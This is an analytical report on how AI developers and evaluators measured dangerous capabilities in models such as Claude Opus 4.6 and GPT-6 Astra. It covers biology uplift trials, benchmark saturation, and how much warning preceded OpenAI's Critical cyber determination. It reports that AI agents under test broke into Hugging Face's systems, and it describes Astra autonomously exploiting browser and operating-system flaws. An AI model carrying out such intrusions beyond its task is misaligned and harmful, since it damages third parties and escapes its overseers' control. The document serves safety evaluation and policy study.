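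Outside tests gave a mixed picture. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI hired to test GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks and was slightly worse than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. In November, Irregular had found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5, although scores on OpenAI's own tests had risen sharply. One likely reason is that Irregular had not made full use of compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a task after filling its working memory. Anyone relying on that result alone would have had no warning, which shows how much notice can depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities.

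OpenAI therefore concluded only that it could not rule out the High level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. Fortune (2026) reported that he posted that the model was the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Anyone who read only Altman's post would have mistaken a precautionary classification for a finding that the model had reached High.

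### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google sets a separate alert threshold for each early-warning test. The alert should go off when a model might reach a critical capability level before the company next runs its tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and harmful manipulation of people.

Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents. That was the position in early 2026, and Google has released newer models since.

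This is the only row in the table in which a developer concluded that its model was still below the threshold, so in principle the warning was the most useful kind, one that leaves time to act. But outsiders can't easily see what the alert changed. Google DeepMind says it already applies safety and security measures before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new set of safeguards on a particular date.

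### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's decision left the company in the "zone of ambiguity", where a model has passed the quick tests but the risk could still be low or high. A model leaves the zone only when there is much stronger evidence in either direction. In February 2026, nine months after leaving open whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous.

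A company can act on ambiguous evidence if it is willing to bear the burden itself, but persuading others is harder. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to convince other companies and governments to act. Instead, it concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, so better tests might not have been enough. Still, a government reluctant to regulate can easily dismiss a company that says only that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

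### The wet-lab trial

To get out of the zone, Anthropic supported a trial in a wet laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The trial came close to the ideal experiment for the novice threshold, using harmless materials instead of a weapon.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind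 and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

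With success rates this low, the trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model after the fact, pooling all the tasks, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also reduce success. The AI group did better on other measures too. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent in the other group), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers chose some of them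 after seeing how few people had finished.

The models struggled most with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. These results fit what OpenAI's experts had said about inexperienced users in July 2025, while the trial was still running.

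The trial therefore suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for Opus 4 before the model could give novices dramatic help, as a safety buffer is meant to ensure. The researchers left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A more skilled user with better tools might also have got more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's funders included the industry's Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

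### Why the best evidence came last

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the trial's first session. That is three times the 79 days between OpenAI's November cyber warning and its High rating. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, too late for participants to use them much, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before the results came out.

Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Cells take days to grow, and novices need weeks to fail and try again. The researchers also had to settle their analysis plan before learning who had used AI, and get experts to consider whether publishing was safe. A developer can run a question-and-answer test on a new model in far less time, but learns much less from it about what people can do with the model.

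An old trial can still be useful if it shows how test scores translate into success in the lab. Developers now know that models could beat experts on written virology questions and still give novices only modest practical help. But this relationship may not last. Hong and colleagues note that participants were held back partly by mistakes in analysing genetic sequences, and that newer AI tools built for biology make far fewer of these mistakes.

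### What to test at the higher tiers

At the lower tier, companies added safeguards before they had proof that their models required them, partly because they could afford to. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same for much stricter protections. A developer that has to halt development, or defend its weights against the best-equipped governments, has a much stronger reason to wait for proof. It is still unclear whether companies will act on "cannot rule out" at the higher tiers, where acting is expensive.

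They will also show whether the best evidence can arrive before the decision. At the lower tier, that evidence came nine months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. A developer could shorten the gap by starting human studies while its models still fail the quick tests. The early results would probably show little uplift, but the researchers would learn how often people succeed without AI, a rate that Hong and colleagues badly overestimated. They could also repeat the study sooner when a stronger model came out.

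## Why do warning tests saturate before the next threshold is reached?

Developers switched on the lower-tier safeguards when their tests could no longer rule out danger. To get notice of the next tier, they need tests that their newest models still fail, and they are running short of such tests. Researchers call this problem saturation, which means that models score so high on a test that it no longer shows how capable they are.

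Some saturation is unavoidable because warning tests use precursor tasks, which are easier than the dangerous ability itself. Models pass these tasks first, so for a period they pass every test while the threshold may be close or still far away. The record clearly shows this period, but the tests have not consistently saturated in the order one would expect, with lower tiers before higher ones.

### An invented example

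Suppose a model's ability and a task's difficulty lie on the same scale, and the chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If every task on a test has difficulty 0, a model with ability −2.2 passes 10 per cent of them and one with ability 2.2 passes 90 per cent. Beyond those points the score hardly changes. On a test of 100 such tasks, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds about 23 passes, but a rise from 4 to 5 adds only about one, and chance alone could change the score by that much.

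Suppose ability grows by 4 units a year and the dangerous threshold is at 6. The test is informative for about 13 months. It then saturates with 3.8 units to go, so the developer learns almost nothing from it in the last 11 months before the threshold. If ability grows twice as fast, this last period shrinks to under six months, but the developer is no better off, because the informative period also halves and safeguards take just as long to build.

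Once a test saturates, the developer can't tell how far away the threshold is or how fast its models are approaching it. Nobody knows how to place an ability such as replacing a whole research staff on the scale of a test, and growth may not be steady. If the developer knew where the threshold lay and growth held at 4 units a year, the gap between saturation and the threshold would do little harm. The developer could note the date on which a model passed half the items and expect to reach a threshold 6 units higher 18 months later.

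A harder test helps because items of difficulty 4 are informative from about 1.8 to 6.2, so they become useful just before the easy items saturate and remain useful until just past the threshold. They give shorter notice, however, since a model passes half of them only six months before it reaches the threshold. A developer therefore needs a series of increasingly difficult tests, and has to finish each one before models saturate the previous one. That means a new test roughly every 13 months if capability grows by 4 units a year, and roughly every seven months if it grows by 8.

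### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of autonomy, so these tests no longer helped to rule out ASL-4. At the time, ASL-4 here meant the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned replacing entry-level researchers. The scores are more mixed than "saturated" suggests.

| Task | Level that Anthropic had set | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
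|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100-fold | Passed: 190-fold at best with the standard set-up, 427-fold with an experimental one |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | Passed: 34-fold |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | Score of 12 | Passed: best scores of about 21 and 22 in two versions |
| Build software that helps a weaker model do better | Score of 0.9 | Passed: best score 0.975 |
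| Do scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | Score of 0.6 | Passed: 0.612 |
| Forecast time series, hard version | Error no higher than 5.3 | Missed: 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90 per cent of checks | Missed: 98 per cent of the basic checks but 66 per cent of the complex ones |
| Fix hard software bugs | More than 22.5 of 45 | Missed: 21.2 on average |

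Most of these tests could still have recorded higher scores. The model barely cleared the line on the research projects, where its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604, and the speed-up tasks have no maximum score. But the tests could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic had set each line so that a model below it was probably not dangerous and had attached no meaning to scores far above it. Anthropic could have kept using some of these tasks to track progress, but it said it would probably drop them.

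The result on low-level code also shows how much scores depend on elicitation. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model fell well short of that speed-up with the standard set-up but far exceeded it with experimental software. Anthropic concluded that the tools may have limited the model's scores more than the model itself did.

The tests also did not saturate in the order of their tiers. The bug-fixing test is part of Anthropic's lower checkpoint, which covers software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the line on this test but passed most of the tests for the tier above. In biology, it passed or roughly matched every ASL-3 mark except one, for designing DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Yet it had largely saturated the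 automated biology tests for ASL-4. A test's tier reflects what its designers thought the threat required, and a lower-tier task can be harder for a model than a higher-tier one.

In Anthropic's automated biology tests for ASL-4, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower of two thresholds on all six computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another set of biology problems. With these tests largely saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on trials that measured how much the model helped people, and on experts who probed it for dangerous abilities. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who used the model made on average 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally counted fewer than 4.5 errors as an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold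 to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out the procedure in a real laboratory. The result was on the safe side of both thresholds, and the lower one leaves later models considerable room to improve before this trial saturates.

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, and the company reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber tests. The model solved nearly all the problems it attempted from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and 66 per cent of a harder set called CyberGym. Anthropic said it could no longer use its benchmarks to track progress. Its testers had also seen abilities that the benchmarks do not capture, including some that the company had expected only later. This is what one would expect in a blind stretch, when models keep improving and the people who work with them notice before the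 improvement shows up in the scores.

The scoring rule made Cybench saturate sooner. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. That suits a warning test, because a real attacker can also keep trying. But if the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 30. In the invented example, that model is at the very bottom of the informative range with one attempt per item, but would look saturated with 30. The real effect is smaller, because a model tends to fail the same task repeatedly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

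Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold.

### Public biology benchmarks

Anthropic wrote many of these tests itself, so its experience might reflect one company's choices, but the public benchmarks that several developers share show a similar pattern. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight companies tested for biological risk. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the published sets. By June 2025, they scored close to full marks on most of them.

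The companies used three public sets most often:

- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg thought that many of them resembled a science quiz. Models had largely saturated it.
- LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In one part the model has to find mistakes that the designers planted in published laboratory procedures, though a real attacker could simply look up the correct procedure. Models had largely saturated the parts that developers used.
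- The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, asks about practical problems in virology whose answers should not be on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Models had passed that average but were still far from full marks.

The two saturated sets are also the least similar to the work of making a pathogen. This fits the idea that models saturate the easier, more distant proxies first, even if the official tiers do not always follow that order.

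A test can stop being useful as a warning well before models reach full marks. On the virology test in February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent, barely above Opus 4.5 at 47.7 but well above the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 39.7. The score can still rise, but the only reference point is now far below it, and nobody has established what 60 or 80 per cent would mean for an attacker. Anthropic had the same difficulty with SecureBio's questions on creative biology, which are meant as a weak proxy for inventing new weapons. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3 per cent, whereas biology PhDs scored 14 per cent on a subset, yet Anthropic could not say where a pass mark should lie. It also worried that a series of small gains could hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it gave the result little weight.

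These tests also age quickly. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its laboratory-procedure questions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in early 2025 that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, as they would if abilities were growing faster than before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of that report and RAND's researchers checked it.)

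A SecureBio researcher also called many of the biology tests "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio has built harder tests, in which models use real tools to carry out several steps of a design task. Its *2025 in Review* describes models' performance on these as improving but inconsistent.

### A scale without a top, and tasks that run out

METR designed its time horizon to avoid the problem of a maximum score. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, and in principle it can grow without limit. To estimate it, METR gives the model a large set of software tasks, most of which it has also paid people to attempt. It then fits a curve like the one in the invented example, with human working time in place of difficulty, and finds the task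 length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

However, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the first model with a result in that range. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR as calling such results "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with more tasks.

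The measurements had become less certain before models reached that limit. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is more than four times the estimate, whereas METR's error bars had usually been a factor of about two either way. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and fitting the curve again. When there are few hard tasks, the answer depends heavily on which of them happen to be in the sample. The METR researcher who explained this admitted to having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, so its later figures differ.)

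There are also few tasks further down the scale. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025, and that a developer could inflate its score by training on the tasks' published topics. A commenter replied that the evidence for rapid growth did not depend on those few tasks, because METR had six years of data and researchers had found similar trends elsewhere. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help much with a warning. A warning has to come from the newest model's score, which depends on the longest and scarcest tasks.

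METR says its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not precisely enough to compare models numerically or project the trend forward. METR therefore could not estimate from these results when a model would reach a higher threshold.

The missing range matters especially for AI research. Anthropic's staff thought Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher partly because it could not manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities. METR's results become unreliable at 16 hours, and a working week is 40. METR's tasks are also more clearly specified than real work and are scored automatically, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Even an accurate measurement of 40 hours would therefore leave some doubt about whether a model could do a researcher's week of work.

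### Putting numbers on a missed threshold

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how much it matters if tests stop short of the threshold. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their simulations, and that testers can rank their tests along it. An AI system can pass only the tests at or below its own level of danger, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger, so the system is at least that dangerous.

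How soon testers notice a crossing depends on the tests' sensitivity, the rate at which they detect danger at each level. If sensitivity is constant, the chance that testers have still not noticed a crossing is e^−(sensitivity × distance past the threshold). If it varies, the exponent is minus the sum of each stretch's length times its sensitivity.

In the simplest simulation, the threshold is at 5 and the tests are equally sensitive at every level. With a sensitivity of 2, testers notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of further progress and almost never miss it. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they notice it after about 1.5 units and have an 8 per cent chance of missing it.

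Bova and colleagues then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 for every level above 6, as if the testers had run out of money or ideas for harder tests. Past the threshold, the weaker testers now have a sensitivity of 0.5 for one unit and 0.1 for the next four. That gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and e^−0.9 is about 0.41, so their chance of missing the crossing rises from 8 to 41 per cent. The stronger testers miss it only about 9 per cent of the time.

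The result is much worse when the threshold lies in the poorly tested region. If it is at 8, the sum is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and both groups have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Excellent tests at the lower levels make no difference, because passing them shows only that a system is at level 6 or above. A developer with good tests for its lower tier and few for the one above is in this situation.

Putting all the effort into tests above the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because testers then have little idea how fast danger is rising before the crossing and may be unprepared when they detect it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate competition that causes developers to cut spending on new tests. Good early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the error grows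 suddenly just past the threshold. They consider this pattern especially dangerous because the early accuracy could convince people that the risks are well understood.

These figures illustrate how the problem works and do not estimate how often real developers miss a threshold. Bova and colleagues chose the sensitivities themselves and could not work out those of real tests by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. They accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some lower-tier tests while passing higher ones, which conflicts with the idea of a single ranking. Real tests also produce false alarms, since a model can pass a precursor test without having the dangerous ability.

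Another mismatch is that the mathematical model tracks a lower limit on danger, based on what tests have demonstrated, whereas developers use most precursor tests to set an upper limit. Bova and colleagues leave that use for later work. Simulated testers who run out of tests go on underestimating the danger, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could no longer tell how close its model was. The simulations therefore describe delays in proving that a system is dangerous better than they describe the loss of evidence that it is safe.

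### Is saturation itself a warning?

The blogger thezvi argues in the first part of his review *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model does extremely well on every test for some property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. Otherwise, he argues, there was no point in setting a threshold for the tests. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down.

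Anthropic says most of its tests could only rule a danger out, so when a model passes them, the company looks for other evidence. Ho and Berg take a similar view of the biology benchmarks, considering low scores reassuring but high scores highly ambiguous. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

Passing every test should worry a developer more when the tests differ more from one another. In an earlier invented example, a model had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Dangerous models passed a precursor test 98 times in 100 and harmless ones 60 times in 100, so a pass raised the chance to 15 per cent. If the model passes six such tests and the results are independent, the chance rises to about 68 per cent, and thezvi's presumption looks sensible. If all six measure the same general skill, the chance stays at 15 per cent. Real tests lie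 somewhere in between. Six sets of biology questions probably give little more information than one, while a mixture of questions, long computing tasks and trials with people should give more.

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post, made the stronger claim that AI companies had already passed many of the proposed limits on AI. It cited the saturation of Anthropic's autonomy tests as evidence that models were far beyond the limit on autonomous replication, because the company could no longer even check. This goes too far, since being unable to show that a model is below a limit doesn't mean it is above it, and Anthropic's tests concerned research work more than self-copying. One commenter objected that there is a very large gap between excelling at benchmarks and posing a danger serious enough to justify a limit. But the commenter didn't establish how large that gap is for any particular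 model, which a developer needs to know.

For years, as Transformer explained, companies implicitly justified releasing their models on the grounds that the models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Once the tests saturate, a company has to find new evidence of inability or show that its safeguards would work even if the model were dangerous. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted in early 2025 that arguments from inability would fail within a year. That was roughly right for Anthropic's automated tests, though the company could still argue inability from its staff survey and its trials with experts.

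Saturation also indicates when to start preparing, but not how much time is left. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met nine months after it reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its autonomy tests. By then it had retired the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the interval only roughly measures how much notice the tests gave. In February 2026 Anthropic expected, "with high probability", that models in the near future could cross AI R&D-4, but the saturated scores could not show whether that would take nine months or three years.

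## Was there notice before a model reached OpenAI's Critical cyber level?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical tier for cyberattacks, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. No developer had previously declared that a model had reached one of the higher tiers. How much notice there was depends on which earlier announcement counts as the warning.

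| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Distance from the determination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | It would treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, its first model at that level | 208 days before |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, still unreleased, was Critical | 25 days before |
| 1 September | It believed that Astra met the Critical threshold | 0 |
| 3 September | It was starting to release Astra | 2 days after |

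Counted from February, the notice was almost seven months, but the February rating was a vague warning. It concerned a lower threshold and included no estimate of how soon a model might reach the next one. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High, so its ratings gave no sign of change until August.

High and Critical may also be closer together than their names imply. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published before the February rating, explained that a High model could "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give real help with complex intrusions. A Critical model does much the same against many hardened systems without human guidance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, without proof that it could do these things, so nobody could tell how far that model was from Critical.

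OpenAI spent most of the 25 days after its August statement deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra already existed on 7 August. OpenAI had been evaluating it for a few days and had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. Smaller-scale work on the model continued during August, so the version OpenAI judged in September may have been a little stronger, but Astra probably had most of that ability at the time of the warning. The warning was still useful against misuse by the public, who could not yet use the model. It was much less useful against dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights or harmful actions by the model itself, because those begin as soon as a model exists. OpenAI also gave little notice of the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI declined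 on 1 September to give a date for a release that began two days later.

In July 2026, before either statement about Astra, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so models that OpenAI had not rated Critical had already carried out an intrusion.

### How OpenAI made the determination

By the time OpenAI tested Astra, models had saturated two of the three tests behind the February rating. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced these tests, its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, with harder benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software.

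Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks, even at its lowest reasoning effort. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and a model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI suspected that the score was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

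Other tests also showed a large step between the two models. OpenAI ran the first two tests in this table, and Irregular, an outside security company that had also tested OpenAI's earlier models, ran the rest.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
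| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from OpenAI's own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. After 29 hours it broke out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

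OpenAI never had evidence this strong that a model had reached the High level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) drops the phrase "cannot rule out" and concludes that Astra met the Critical threshold. But a test this close to the threshold gives little notice. Any earlier warning had to come from easier tests and from trends across models, and outsiders had been publishing both.

### What outsiders had measured

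The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, tracks a cyber time horizon like METR's measure for software, but at an 80 per cent success rate. It uses a suite of narrow hacking exercises, and AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and relies on estimates for the rest. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

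In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made that figure public in December. In February 2026 AISI internally revised its estimate to 4.7 months. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

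The earlier acceleration does not seem to depend on one model or one method. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

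AISI's suite then ran short of hard tasks, as METR's did. Only six of its exercises take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The range is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

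*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of an AISI range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. The average number of steps completed gave an earlier hint than full completions did. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had never finished the first range but averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview.

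The April result was the earliest clear outside sign that models were close to carrying out whole attacks alone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 147 days before OpenAI's determination. AISI's earlier estimate of faster growth did not show what models could do from start to finish. The April result came from a rival's model, so a developer that watched only its own tests would have missed it.

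### Could a trend line have given the date?

Nobody had placed OpenAI's Critical level on AISI's scale, and AISI warned in May that its evidence could not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

Suppose a forecaster had tried anyway in February, starting from GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model. Lyptus found that it completed tasks of about three hours half the time. If that length doubled every 5.7 months, later models would reach about seven hours by 1 September. AISI's two growth rates would give a 1.8-fold or 2.7-fold increase over the same period. The forecaster would have got the date right only by assuming that a Critical model could complete tasks two or three times as long as GPT-5.3-Codex could. OpenAI's definitions neither support nor exclude that assumption.

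A trend line would probably have given too late a date. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, almost five doublings short of eight hours. At one doubling every eight months, models would reach eight hours at the end of 2028, and at one every 4.7 months, in the late summer of 2027. But Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's eight-hour tasks by May 2026. The comparison is rough, because six tasks are too few to measure a horizon well and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time. Still, those weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an error of more than a year.

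AISI also forecast slower progress than occurred. After April it built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way through. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI expected no public model to finish Zero Energy in 2026.

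AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range was already too easy for the best models the first time AISI used it. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The jump from never to always succeeding probably exaggerates the change in ability, because the range counts only completed attacks, not partial progress. Even so, there was no period in between when the results would have been a useful warning.

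Between the end of July and 26 October, a crucial period, AISI's blog also carried no new measurement of how well the strongest closed models could hack. In August, the latest figures for the trend were still those from May.

### Who acted on the signals

Anthropic acted on its own results in April. When it announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. In May, AISI urged organisations to strengthen their defences while they still had time.

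After February, OpenAI mostly prepared for misuse by customers, strengthening its cyber safeguards with each new release. In its tests of requests designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was less ready for a Critical model inside its own systems. It introduced strict controls on training and testing only after the July intrusions, and added encryption of Astra's weights and closer monitoring once it suspected the model might be Critical. OpenAI had to pause some internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

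In its 7 August warning, OpenAI cited its own evaluations and expert assessments but did not mention AISI's trend or the April result. Those may have influenced its planning, but there is no public sign that OpenAI used them to estimate when it would need Critical safeguards.

OpenAI's determination was a warning to organisations that have to defend themselves. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed about as well in cyber as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the NCSC, expects this to happen during 2027. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments only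 after the Zero Energy result. On either estimate, that left them a few months before open models matched Astra.

### Was the declaration a precaution?

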